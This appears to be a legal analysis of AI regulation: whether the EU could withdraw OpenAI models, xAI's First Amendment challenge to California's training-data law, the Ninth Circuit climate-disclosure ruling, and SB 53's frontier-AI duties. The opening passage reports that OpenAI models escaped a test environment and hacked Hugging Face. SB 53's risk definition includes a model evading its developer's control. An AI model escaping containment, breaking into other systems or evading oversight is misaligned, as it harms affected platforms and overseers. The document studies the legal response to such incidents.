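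OpenAI would first argue that the AI Act does not apply, because Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, says in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) that the law "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), an unnamed Commission official replied that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and then affects the EU market, and said this had happened with Hugging Face.

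The text of the Act supports arguments on both sides. The exclusion in Article 2 does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines that as a deliberate trial outside the laboratory, so an accidental escape does not qualify. The Commission has a better argument from Article 55, which requires developers to mitigate systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its sale or use. OpenAI would answer that Article 55 cannot extend the Act to activities that Article 2 excludes. But OpenAI may have weakened that answer by notifying the EU of the hack under the AI Act, as Euractiv has reported it did.

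This dispute matters more for a fine than for a withdrawal. To fine OpenAI for poor containment, the Commission would have to show that the Act applied during the test. But it can withdraw only a model that is now on the market, where the Act plainly applies. It would then cite the escape only as evidence of what the model can do, which Article 2(8) does not prevent.

The Commission would then have to show several things:

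- The model that customers use shares the dangerous behaviour. If OpenAI had released a different or retrained version, the AI Office would need to test that version.
- The risk is systemic and affects the EU as a whole. The breach of a platform with many European customers is a good start, but one incident may not be enough.
- Withdrawal would reduce the risk, and milder measures would not reduce it sufficiently.
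- The benefit justifies the cost to OpenAI and to the businesses that have built products on the model.

The first point is easier to meet than in many precautionary cases, because the hack happened and OpenAI confirmed it, so the danger is not mere conjecture. The order would probably fail on the third point. The models escaped from OpenAI's own test environment, and OpenAI could keep testing them there after withdrawing them from sale. Stronger isolation, closer monitoring and no live internet access during tests would address the cause much more directly. The Commission could demand these measures if its evaluation supported them, or OpenAI could offer them. Article 93 lets the Commission make a developer's commitments binding and close the matter.

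OpenAI would also argue that the order breached its freedom to conduct a business and lacked adequate reasons. If Anthropic's models stayed on sale after similar incidents, it would argue unequal treatment too. If the Commission had skipped the hearing or the cost assessment, those would be OpenAI's easiest points to win.

On the facts made public so far, a full withdrawal would probably not survive. The result could change if the released model repeatedly broke into other systems when the AI Office gave it ordinary customer tasks, especially if OpenAI had tried and failed to fix the problem. Even then, the Commission should first consider restricting the model's use as an agent while leaving the chatbot available.

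Even if OpenAI won, the judgment might come too late to help it much. Pfizer failed to get the virginiamycin ban suspended in 1999 and lost the main case three years later. BASF won its case over fipronil, but only after nearly five years, and fipronil's approval had expired by then. A frontier model can be obsolete within a year, so a developer that fails to get an order suspended would be suing mainly for damages and a precedent. That gives it a strong reason to offer commitments instead.

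### No court challenge so far

As of 6 December 2026, there were no public reports of a developer going to the EU courts to challenge a measure under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The courts take some weeks to publish notice of new cases, so a very recent one could have been missed. The Commission has announced no fine or withdrawal order under these rules, so developers do not yet have much to challenge. A simple request for information is probably not a decision they can challenge. According to Euractiv, a company can be fined for not answering such a request only after the Commission has sent another.

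Bot Mutiny reports that a legal nonprofit has already sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face hack, under California's computer crime law.

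## xAI's challenge to California's training-data law

On 29 December 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the developer of the chatbot Grok, sued California over AB 2013, which requires AI developers to publish a summary of their training data. Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires much the same. The case, *X.AI v. Bonta*, named after California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, matters beyond training data because publishing facts is one of the mildest safety duties. If this duty violates the First Amendment, most duties that make a developer speak in public probably do too.

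xAI lost the first round in March 2026 and appealed to the Ninth Circuit.

### What developers must publish

AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers anyone who offers a generative AI system to Californians, free or for money, and it reaches back to systems released since January 2022. The developer must post a "high-level summary" of its datasets on its website. As the judge's order, excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment*, lists them, the summary must address at least twelve topics:

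- the sources or owners of the datasets;
- how the datasets further the system's intended purpose;
- the number of data points, for which ranges are enough;
- the types of data points;
- whether the datasets include material under copyright, trademark or patent, or are entirely in the public domain;
- whether the developer bought or licensed them;
- whether they include personal information;
- whether they include aggregate consumer information;
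- whether the developer cleaned or modified the data, and why;
- when the developer collected the data, and whether it is still collecting;
- when it first used the datasets;
- whether it used synthetic data.

The law exempts some security, aviation and defence systems, but it has no exemption for trade secrets. It sets no penalty of its own. In *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, Sokhansanj (2026) expects California to enforce the law through its general unfair competition law.

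OpenAI and Anthropic have posted summaries without suing. OpenAI's summary lists only broad sources, such as public material, partnerships, users and human trainers, according to Popular AI (2026) in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. xAI also posted a short summary as a precaution and says that it reveals no trade secrets, but objects that California might demand more.

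How much detail the summaries must include affects nearly every argument in the case. California has to argue that the summaries are general enough to reveal no secrets but specific enough to be useful.

### Why the judge refused to block the law

xAI asked for a preliminary injunction in January 2026. It argued that AB 2013 compelled it to speak, took its trade secrets without payment and was unconstitutionally vague. Judge Jesus Bernal of the federal district court refused the injunction on 4 March.

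xAI argued that strict scrutiny should apply to its speech claim because the law dictates what a developer must say. *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) quotes a legislative analysis about data full of "biases" and argues that California had a political motive, to influence what Grok says by exposing its training data. Bernal noted that the quotation came from a labour federation that supported the bill. He found nothing in the law that would let California regulate a model because of its data.

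He then held that the summaries were probably commercial speech. A web page about datasets does not fit the Supreme Court's usual definition, which is speech that does no more than propose a transaction, but the Ninth Circuit also includes required disclosures that inform people about a transaction they might make. Bernal reasoned that people choose between competing AI models, and that someone with medical questions may want to know whether a model was trained on medical data.

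He had a precedent in *PhRMA v. Stolfi* (2025), where the Ninth Circuit upheld an Oregon law that makes drug companies explain certain price increases and treated those explanations as commercial speech. A requirement to disclose facts about a dataset looks easier to defend than a requirement that a company give reasons for its prices.

Bernal's next step, choosing intermediate scrutiny, was more doubtful. He wrote that he might be inclined to find the summaries factual, uncontroversial and not unduly burdensome, which are the conditions for *Zauderer* review. He declined to apply *Zauderer* because the Supreme Court has rarely used it outside misleading advertising. That is hard to reconcile with the Ninth Circuit's 2019 decision on mobile phone warnings, which held that *Zauderer* applies even when the government is not trying to prevent deception. Bernal could cite *Stolfi*, however, where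 the same court had used intermediate scrutiny. If he did choose the wrong test, the mistake helped xAI, because intermediate scrutiny is harder for the government to satisfy.

xAI lost anyway. Bernal thought it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could learn anything useful from the summaries. But he also said that evidence might later show that they do little for consumers, or that the law demands more than it needs to. Consumer curiosity is generally not enough to justify compelled speech, and California had yet to prove that it had more than that to offer. He therefore saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would win, which falls short of the probability that an injunction requires.

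That reasoning gives xAI a good argument on appeal. Under intermediate scrutiny the government must justify its law, and the Supreme Court held in *Gonzales v. O Centro* (2006) that whoever bears the burden of proof at trial also bears it at the preliminary injunction stage. Bernal therefore arguably erred in counting the thin record against xAI instead of California. The state can answer that a modest disclosure requirement needs little proof beyond common sense, and that the disclosure is obviously valuable to at least some buyers.

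The vagueness claim was weaker. A law is too vague if ordinary people cannot tell what it requires, or if it gives officials no real standard for enforcing it. xAI objected that AB 2013 does not define "dataset" or "data point", and that a summary might have to run to 100 words or 100 pages. Bernal noted that xAI used "dataset" without difficulty throughout its own complaint. The law's twelve topics also give developers more guidance than some laws that courts have upheld. He left open whether the law covers only data used in "training" or all data used in "development", which could be a much larger amount, though California could settle this with brief guidance.

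### When publishing a trade secret is a taking

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. A trade secret can be private property under this rule. A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors do not know it and that its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep secret.

The main precedent is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto gave the Environmental Protection Agency data on its pesticides in order to register them, and later objected when the law allowed the agency to use and disclose the data. The Supreme Court asked what Monsanto could reasonably have expected when it submitted each batch. From 1972 to 1978 federal law guaranteed that trade secrets would be kept confidential, so violating that guarantee could be a taking. Monsanto had no claim for data it submitted before 1972, when there was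 no such guarantee, or after 1978, when the law gave notice that the agency might disclose the data.

Dates also matter for xAI, which began developing models in early 2023. Legislators introduced AB 2013 in January 2024, and the governor signed it that September. xAI's best claim therefore concerns data it acquired in 2023 for Grok-1. Data it acquired for later models after the law passed is more like Monsanto's submissions after 1978. But rivals would gain least from learning about Grok-1, xAI's oldest model, unless xAI still uses the same data.

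Even for 2023, xAI relies on general state and federal trade-secret laws, not a promise of confidentiality like the one Monsanto had. In *Monsanto* the Court refused to read a general ban on officials leaking trade secrets as such a promise. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI’s Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, adds that California already makes companies disclose chemicals in products such as cookware and pesticides, so a new industry could expect similar rules. He thinks applying the law back to 2022 is harder to defend, because a developer cannot avoid a duty by leaving a market it has already served.

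xAI puts the claim in two ways. The bolder is that AB 2013 is a taking *per se*, which needs no weighing of interests. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court found such a taking where California let union organisers enter farms, because this took away the owners' right to exclude people. xAI argues that a trade secret consists of little except the right to exclude others. That is clever, but Hattingh knows of no company that has won on this theory with a trade secret.

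The other argument is that AB 2013 is a *regulatory taking*. To decide this, courts weigh the economic harm, the owner's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action. xAI's best precedent is *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), in which the federal appeals court in Boston struck down a Massachusetts law requiring tobacco companies to disclose the ingredients of each cigarette brand. The companies could show that the lists would help competitors copy their recipes.

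xAI offered nothing so concrete. In a passage quoted by Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026), Bernal complained of its "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. The motion does read that way. It explains that a developer might train a model on cases from the website Justia instead of the courts' own sites, or might assemble legal briefs that its rivals lack. A judge cannot tell from this whether xAI has done anything of the kind.

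Better evidence could change the result. Suppose xAI had licensed an archive of engineering records that no other developer knew about. xAI could describe the archive to the judge under seal, show how much the records improved Grok, and estimate what it would lose if competitors licensed them too. It would also have to prove that AB 2013 requires it to name the archive. If a description such as "licensed technical documents" is enough, xAI can comply without revealing the secret, so there is no taking.

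The published summaries make that last point hard to argue. Sokhansanj notes that if the attorney general accepts summaries like OpenAI's, xAI would have to explain why its own summary must reveal more. European law could weaken the claim further, since a developer that publishes a fact to comply with Article 53 of the AI Act can no longer call it a secret in California.

Even if xAI proves a taking, a court might not block the law. The Supreme Court said in *Knick v. Township of Scott* (2019) that courts should generally not stop a taking if the owner can sue for compensation. xAI says AB 2013 offers no way to obtain compensation, but California's courts hear compensation claims against the state. xAI would have to show that such a claim is inadequate, perhaps because every update to Grok would require another lawsuit.

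### The appeal

In its opening brief in May, xAI called Bernal's decision "flawed from top to bottom" (Moreno, 2026, *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*). Its arguments are mostly about legal categories. It says that commercial speech covers only proposals to buy or sell, and that *Zauderer* covers only corrections to misleading advertising. It distinguishes *Stolfi* on the ground that drug companies in Oregon report to an agency, whereas AB 2013 makes developers address the public directly. This distinction is weak because the Oregon agency publishes much of what it receives.

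California answered in July that the summaries are "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). Popular AI reports that the state also argued that the law requires only high-level descriptions and that xAI has not identified a specific trade secret it would have to publish. In September xAI replied that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what to collect.

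Several outside groups filed briefs supporting California. The most detailed is Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), which 28 scholars and organisations joined. It compares the summaries to ingredient labels and points out that xAI's own lawyer made the same comparison when arguing in court about trade secrets. The comparison helps California because a food label lists ingredients without giving the recipe.

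This brief also supplies much of the evidence that Bernal found missing. Hospitals and financial advisers may need information about a model's training data to meet their own legal duties. Researchers have found images of child sexual abuse in widely used training datasets, and models can sometimes reproduce personal information from their training data. These interests are stronger than curiosity, though it is less certain that the summaries serve them. A summary that lists only "public internet data" would not show a parent whether the data included abuse images.

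xAI's best practical argument is that customers care about how well a model performs, which they can learn from test results. AI researchers gave a good answer in a brief described in MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026). A developer may have trained its model on the test questions, and then a high score says little about the model's ability. Knowing where the data came from, and when the developer collected it, would at least help outsiders to judge that risk.

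Two of the twelve topics are more open to challenge than the rest because they require a developer to give reasons. It must explain how its datasets further the system's purpose and why it cleaned or modified the data. The Ninth Circuit has been stricter about compelled opinions, for instance when it ruled against a California law on how social media companies moderate controversial posts. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology replies that developers' reasons for cleaning data are not controversial. That is true of removing duplicates, but less obviously true of removing extremist political content.

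The Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026), which xAI filed in another case, had raised the same worry. It suggests that a state could make Rolex explain how it chooses who may buy a coveted watch. California needs a limit it can defend. It could say that a state may require facts about the product that are useful to the people who buy or use it, as long as the burden is small. That limit would protect most of AB 2013 without allowing a state to demand such an explanation from Rolex.

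The court had published no decision by 28 November. Developers must still comply with the law, and Bernal has paused the case before him. The pause delays fact-finding that he said might have helped xAI.

### What each ruling would mean

The choice of test matters more for other laws than for this one.

| Test | Effect on AB 2013 | Effect on other duties to publish facts |
|---|---|---|
| *Zauderer* review | Almost certainly survives | Most survive if they are factual, useful and cheap to meet |
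| Intermediate scrutiny | Probably survives, perhaps after a trial about its usefulness | The state needs evidence that publication helps, and lawsuits become more attractive |
| Strict scrutiny | Probably falls | Most are in danger, including many outside AI |

Under strict scrutiny, even a law that requires publication to help prevent mass deaths could fail. The aim would be compelling, but the developer could argue that a confidential report to a regulator would achieve it with less compelled speech. A law requiring only reports to an authority would then be much more likely to survive than one requiring publication.

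The ruling's breadth also matters. The Ninth Circuit could rule against xAI only because its evidence was too thin, leaving xAI free to return with a better record. A narrow win for xAI might block the two topics that require developers to give reasons, or bar California from demanding trade secrets. The legislature could fix either problem, for example by letting developers redact trade secrets, as SB 53 does. A broad holding that commercial speech means only proposals to buy or sell would do far more damage. Developers could also cite it as persuasive authority against the laws in New York and Illinois.

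Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* quotes two campaigners who think xAI will probably lose. Both support the law, so their prediction is weak evidence, but precedent also favors California. The three appeal judges cannot overrule *Stolfi* or the phone-warning case. To apply strict scrutiny, they would have to explain why a list of data sources is less commercial than a drug company's reasons for raising a price. California will probably win, under either *Zauderer* or intermediate scrutiny.

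The Supreme Court could undo that. The drug companies have asked it to review *Stolfi*, now called *PhRMA v. O'Day*, and on 22 June 2026 the Court invited the federal government's views. *Justices' "CVSG" Signals Interest in Drug Companies' Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech* (Morgan, 2026) reports that the Court eventually hears about 70–75% of cases in which it issues this invitation. Morgan works for a legal group that opposes the Oregon law. The first question is whether correcting "information asymmetries" about a product is enough to justify a reporting duty. If the Court says no, California would lose the main precedent behind Bernal's ruling and have to rely on older cases about warnings.

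SCOTUSblog's *PhRMA v. O'Day* (2026) describes the second question as whether companies in "highly regulated" industries can ever reasonably expect to keep their trade secrets. A win for the drug companies on this point would help xAI less, because few laws regulated AI training in 2023 and California could not easily have argued that xAI was in a highly regulated industry. xAI would still have to show the court that it has a trade secret.

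## California's climate reports: facts upheld, risk assessments blocked

The Ninth Circuit's decision in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez* on 9 November 2026 is the clearest guidance so far on which reports a state can demand from a company. The court let California require large companies to report their own greenhouse gas emissions. It blocked the state from requiring them to report their suppliers' and customers' emissions, or to publish assessments of how climate change might harm their business. The judges deciding xAI's appeal, which the court heard nine days later, have to follow that ruling.

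### Two laws, three disclosures

Governor Gavin Newsom signed both laws in October 2023. SB 253 requires companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue to report emissions every year if they do business in California. The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026) gives the court's estimate that the law covers about 1,971 companies. It sorts emissions into three "scopes". For a chain of bakeries, they would look like this:

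- **Scope 1** is what the chain emits itself, from its gas ovens and delivery vans.
- **Scope 2** comes from producing the electricity and heat it buys.
- **Scope 3** is everything else in its value chain, such as growing the wheat and making the packaging.

Companies had to file their first Scope 1 and 2 reports by 10 November 2026, the day after the ruling. Scope 3 reports were to follow in 2027.

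SB 261 applies to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, about 2,675 of them. Every two years, they would have to publish a report on their climate-related financial risks. The report would also have to describe steps to mitigate those risks (Jones Day, 2025). The bakery chain might have to discuss whether drought could raise the price of flour or a future carbon tax could make its ovens too expensive to run.

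The US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups sued in January 2024. Judge Otis Wright, of the federal district court in Los Angeles, refused to block either law. According to the law firm FBT Gibbons, he found the emissions figures "purely factual and uncontroversial" and thought SB 261 would probably survive intermediate scrutiny. The Ninth Circuit suspended SB 261 in November 2025 while it considered the appeal, but gave no reasons.

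### A company's own emissions

Judge Jacqueline Nguyen, writing for the majority, classed Scope 1 and 2 reports as commercial speech because they contain facts about a company's own operations and bear on investors' decisions, according to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026). She compared the reports to product warnings, since high emissions may signal a greater risk of poor returns.

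The challengers had argued for strict scrutiny. In its *Opening Brief*, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce accused the legislature of openly using compelled speech to "shame and pressure" companies. The majority replied that no company had to accept blame, attach any moral meaning to its emissions or endorse California's climate policy. That reply doesn't address the legislature's motive, but it is fair about the content of the reports. A company that reports 40,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide has expressed no opinion, even if a campaigner later uses the figure against it.

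The court applied intermediate scrutiny and did not decide whether the more lenient *Zauderer* test was available. California had two substantial interests, informing investors and reducing emissions. On the second, the court credited studies showing that companies cut emissions by roughly 7% to 8% when they had to report their Scope 1 and 2 emissions. That cut is modest, but a law need not solve the whole problem to survive intermediate scrutiny. California also relied on more than common sense, which was most of what it could offer in the training-data case.

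The state did worse with its third interest, preventing misleading speech. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) reports that California accused some companies of lobbying against climate laws while advertising themselves as green. The court said that this was not inherently misleading, and that the record did not show that companies that discussed climate change routinely misled people. A state should therefore not rely on suspicion of an industry to justify a reporting duty.

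The challengers also proposed milder rules, such as applying the duty only to public companies or having the state estimate emissions itself. The court rejected the first because private companies also borrow money and sell shares, and the second because a company can calculate emissions from its own fuel bills more accurately than an official can estimate them.

### Emissions elsewhere in the value chain

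The court held that Scope 3 figures are not commercial speech, although they are also numbers, because they concern "diffuse third-party conduct" and are too loosely connected to a company's own operations and capital transactions. Strict scrutiny therefore applied, and the requirement probably failed it.

The main problem was accuracy. The bakery chain does not know how much fertiliser each wheat farmer used, so it would have to ask every supplier or rely on industry averages. Morrison Foerster reports that the court considered neither method accurate enough to justify compelling companies to report when the state could encourage voluntary reporting or make its own estimates. The court also thought that a supplier's emissions were too weak an indicator of the reporting company's prospects to be relevant to investors. And California had no evidence that Scope 3 reports reduce emissions, since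 the studies behind the 7% to 8% figure covered the other two scopes.

The line between Scopes 2 and 3 is less natural than the ruling suggests. Scope 2 emissions also come from somebody else's property, usually a power station. The best explanation for treating them as the company's own is that the company chooses how much electricity it uses and can measure it with a meter. On that view, the test is whether the company has reliable information about something it controls.

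Scope 3 also shows that being factual is not enough for a required disclosure to survive in court. A company can estimate the emissions from a tonne of wheat without expressing an opinion, but the state probably cannot require the estimate. A critic could say that the court underrated investors' interest in these figures. If a carbon tax made wheat much more expensive, it would hurt the bakery chain as well as the farmers, and Scope 3 figures would give investors some warning of that. The court evidently thought this warning was too weak to justify the requirement.

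### Why the risk reports failed

All three judges agreed that California could not enforce SB 261 for now. The majority found that the law compels "subjective ideological assessments" and makes companies answer "a speculative and contested policy question". The majority contrasted these "value-laden" judgments on a "politically fraught" subject with simply providing facts (Stempel, 2026, *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws*).

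Morrison Foerster's account describes two complaints. The first is that a company would have to predict uncertain events, including new legislation, lawsuits and damage to its reputation. The second is that it would have to make normative judgments about how climate change should influence its business model and planning. A company that expects climate policy to collapse soon, or thinks it should leave the climate to governments, would have to discuss the subject in a framework the state chose.

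Under strict scrutiny, California then had to show that nothing less restrictive would work. The court suggested rewarding companies for voluntary disclosure and said that the state could reduce emissions by regulating them directly. A cap on emissions would cost most companies far more than a report, but the First Amendment protects their speech rather than their profits, so a required report can be harder to defend in court than a more expensive limit on conduct.

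The strongest defence of SB 261 came from the U.C. Berkeley Center for Consumer Law & Economic Justice's *Brief of Amicus Curiae U.C. Berkeley Center for Consumer Law* (2025). The Center argued that the law requires companies to report how climate change affects them, not what they think about it. A farm business can describe its exposure to drought without taking a side on energy policy. The legislature adopted voluntary standards that businesses had designed and many large companies already followed, and the Center cited climate reports by Chevron, Meta and Wells Fargo.

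This argument is good for physical risks such as floods. It is weaker for risks that depend on politics, because a company cannot estimate the effect of future climate laws without predicting which laws will pass. The existence of voluntary reports shows that they are feasible and useful, but under strict scrutiny it also helps the challengers, who can argue that the state has no need to compel what companies already do by choice. Any state that turns a voluntary AI safety practice into law will face the same difficulty.

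### The partial dissent and the next steps

Judge Mark Bennett would have blocked both laws in full. He disagreed with the majority's result only on Scopes 1 and 2, which survived two to one. One of the two votes came from Kiyo Matsumoto, a district judge from Brooklyn sitting temporarily with the court. WilmerHale describes Bennett as concurring partly "in the judgment", which usually means accepting a result without adopting all the reasons for it. A larger panel of the Ninth Circuit could easily divide differently.

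Judge Wright must still decide whether SB 253 can stand without Scope 3, which WilmerHale calls the most consequential question left open. If it cannot, he will probably have to block the surviving Scope 1 and 2 requirements as well. California has the better argument. Scopes 1 and 2 can work by themselves, since companies were due to file those reports a year before any Scope 3 report. The challengers will have to argue that the legislature would not have passed the law without Scope 3, and they can point out that a company's value chain often produces most of its emissions. But a legislature that wanted all three scopes would presumably have preferred a law covering only Scopes 1 and 2 to no law at all.

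WilmerHale estimated that the deadline for requesting a rehearing was around 23 November. The Dispute Index updated its timeline of the case that day and listed no request, although courts often grant extra time. Without a rehearing or an extension, the parties have until 8 February 2027 to ask the Supreme Court to take the case. The Chamber has said it will seek permanent injunctions. The November ruling concerned only a preliminary injunction, so California can still present better evidence at trial.

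### Three earlier defeats for California

The Ninth Circuit built on three decisions against California. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court considered two notices that the state required from crisis pregnancy centres, which generally oppose abortion. Licensed centres had to tell patients that California offered free or low-cost services, including abortion, and give a telephone number. Unlicensed centres had to say that they were not licensed medical facilities.

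The notice for licensed centres was true and expressed no opinion, but the Court refused to apply *Zauderer* because the notice concerned the state's services instead of the centres' own and because abortion is a controversial topic. California could have told women about its programmes through its own advertising. The notice for unlicensed centres was about the centres themselves, but it also failed, because California had not shown that patients were confused and because the rules required the notice in as many as 13 languages. The Court added that it was not questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings or factual, uncontroversial disclosures about products.

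*NIFLA* therefore did not depend on a distinction between facts and judgments. The Ninth Circuit developed that distinction in two cases that the same three judges, including Bennett, heard on the same day in July 2024.

The first ruling concerned a law to protect children online. Businesses had to assess whether each service's design could harm children, including by exposing them to "harmful, or potentially harmful" content, and make a timed plan to reduce the risks before children used the service. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, Judge Milan Smith (2024) held that the state probably could not make businesses "opine on and mitigate" the risk that children would see harmful material. A website would have to decide, for instance, whether an article about eating disorders was dangerous or helpful, and restrict it if it was dangerous.

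In that ruling on children's websites, the court applied the First Amendment to the reports even though they were confidential and went to the attorney general only on request. Requiring reports to an authority is therefore not automatically safe. The court also indicated that a duty to measure and report other kinds of risk from a service might be acceptable. It objected to this duty because the risk consisted of exposure to speech the state disliked.

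Nineteen days later, in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, Smith (2024) reversed a trial judge's ruling on a social media law. The law required large platforms to report to the attorney general twice a year on whether their terms of service defined hate speech, extremism, disinformation, harassment, foreign political interference and, after an amendment, drug distribution. Platforms also had to provide those definitions and count the posts flagged in each category. The trial judge had upheld the law on the ground that platforms only had to describe policies they already had. Smith held that the reports were not commercial speech and that requiring them probably failed strict scrutiny.

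Publishing a statement such as "We removed 12,000 posts for hate speech" means taking a position on a disputed question, because the number depends on what the platform counts as hate speech. The trial judge's view was still understandable, since the statement looks like a fact. The law professor Eric Goldman, quoted by the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), had warned that naming the categories would push platforms to make decisions that pleased regulators. The panel left open whether California could make platforms submit the plain text of their terms and describe how they enforce them, without mentioning the disputed categories.

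### Where facts end and judgments begin

Together, the cases suggest that a state may require a company to report facts about its own business or products if those facts are useful to people who deal with the company. The state usually may not require the company to evaluate a contested public question in terms the state has chosen. The Oregon drug-price law in the table is the one upheld in *Stolfi*.

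| What the company must say | Mainly factual? | About its own business? | Politically contested? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions from its operations and purchased energy | Yes | Yes | The subject is, the figures less so | Probably lawful |
| Reasons for raising a drug's price | Partly | Yes | Somewhat | Lawful |
| Emissions elsewhere in its value chain | Estimates | No | The subject is, the figures less so | Probably unlawful |
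| The state's abortion services | Yes | No | Yes | Probably unlawful |
| Whether and how it defines hate speech | Partly | Yes | Yes | Probably unlawful |
| Whether its service may expose children to harmful content | No | Yes | Yes | Probably unlawful |
| How climate change may affect its business and plans | Partly | Yes | Yes | Probably unlawful |

No single column explains the results, and the courts have not said which matters most. A forecast can involve judgment and still be hardly political, such as an engineer's estimate of how long a bridge will last. The Ninth Circuit objected to SB 261's reports as both speculative and political, so it did not have to decide whether it would block a report that was speculative but not political.

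The obvious criticism is that every risk report mixes facts with judgments. Suppose the bakery chain has a warehouse on the coast. It could report that floods closed the warehouse for nine days last year, that a flood will probably close it for a month before 2040, and that the chain should therefore stop building near the sea. Only the first statement is plainly a fact, but a report limited to such facts would leave out the company's expectations, which investors most want to know.

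Emissions reports also require judgments, such as which subsidiaries to count and how much carbon dioxide to assume for each unit of electricity. But SB 253 relies on an established accounting standard, so honest accountants with the same records should arrive at similar figures, while honest executives could read the same climate research and disagree completely about what their company should do. Asking whether honest people with the same information would reach similar answers seems more useful than asking whether a statement is "really" a fact, because an outsider can apply that test to each question in a law.

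A harder objection is that the majority's reasoning on emissions undermines its reasoning on risk. It called emissions figures commercial speech because they help investors judge risk, but a company's own assessment of that risk would surely help them more. The majority's best answer is that the state can supply investors with facts and leave them to draw conclusions. This works when outsiders have enough information to do so, but works badly when only the company has the expertise to interpret its figures, which is common in AI.

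### Securities filings and product warnings

American securities law requires listed companies to tell investors about the main risks to their business, and about trends and uncertainties they expect to affect their results. These are predictions, and courts have long given the government wide latitude to require them. If compelled judgments were always suspect, much of securities law would be too.

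The 2024 climate rule from the federal markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), shows how close SB 261 came to this tradition. According to Fortune (2024), the final rule dropped Scope 3 but required companies to disclose climate risks reasonably likely to have a material effect on them. Commissioner Uyeda (2024) objected that the SEC did not require such prescriptive, forward-looking disclosure for any other risk. Crenshaw answered in *Statement by Commissioner Crenshaw on Final Rules Regarding Mandatory Climate Risk Disclosures* that investors had been asking for consistent and reliable information for years. The rule never took effect, and Earthjustice (2026) reports that the SEC proposed in June 2026 to rescind it.

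SB 261 differs from ordinary securities law in two ways that probably mattered. It covers private companies that don't offer securities to the public. It also singles out one politically divisive risk and tells companies how to discuss it, whereas ordinary securities law lets a company identify its own main risks and leave out trivial ones. A state that wants to defend a disclosure law by analogy to securities law should therefore tie the disclosure duty to the company's actual investors and let the company decide which risks are material.

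Other appeals courts have differed slightly on which disclosures the government can require. In 2015 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. rejected a requirement that companies say their products had not been found "conflict free" if the minerals in them might have financed armed groups in or around Congo. The court objected to the moral accusation in the label, but most of the duty to investigate and report on the minerals survived. In 2023 the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, accepted under *Zauderer* that companies could be required to explain why they were buying back their own shares. It later struck down that rule because the SEC had not properly assessed the costs. Both decisions fit the Ninth Circuit's approach to emissions, but the second counts against the view that requiring a company to give reasons always means requiring it to give opinions.

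Courts treat the product warning "Smoking causes lung cancer" as a fact, even though it is a conclusion drawn from decades of research, because the evidence is overwhelming. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit upheld even pictorial warnings on cigarettes as factual and uncontroversial. The cancer warning for glyphosate failed in court because the science was still in dispute. So a state can require a company to state a scientific conclusion only once it is settled, whereas EU courts let authorities act as a precaution when a danger is serious but uncertain.

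A state could fill part of that gap by asking companies for the evidence behind a risk assessment instead of the assessment itself. Morrison Foerster says California's legislature may try again on climate in 2027. The legislature could replace the single narrative report in SB 261 with separate questions about which of a company's buildings are in flood zones, what it lost to extreme weather over the past five years and what it pays for insurance. The answers would probably count as facts about the company's own operations, and if a court struck down one question, the others could survive.

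The legislature could also require companies to publish any climate risk assessment they have already written for their own use. *X Corp.* left a similar question open, and a company that must hand over an existing document does not have to form an opinion for the state. It would still have to publish opinions it had meant to keep private, so this requirement would be legally riskier than requiring a list of flood zones. It might also lead some companies to stop writing assessments.

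## State frontier AI laws tested duty by duty

In the climate case, the Ninth Circuit distinguished between a company's facts and its judgments, and the duties in California's SB 53 split roughly in half along that line. Frontier developers must report accidents to the state, which involves facts, and publish summaries of how they assess the risk of future disasters, which involves judgments. A challenger would therefore do much better against some duties than against others. Most of the arguments also apply to New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which copy much of SB 53's wording.

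### What the three laws require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers companies that have trained, or started training, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. The heaviest duties apply to *large* frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

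The law is about *catastrophic risk*, a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things in that incident:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human supervision;
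- evaded the control of its developer or user.

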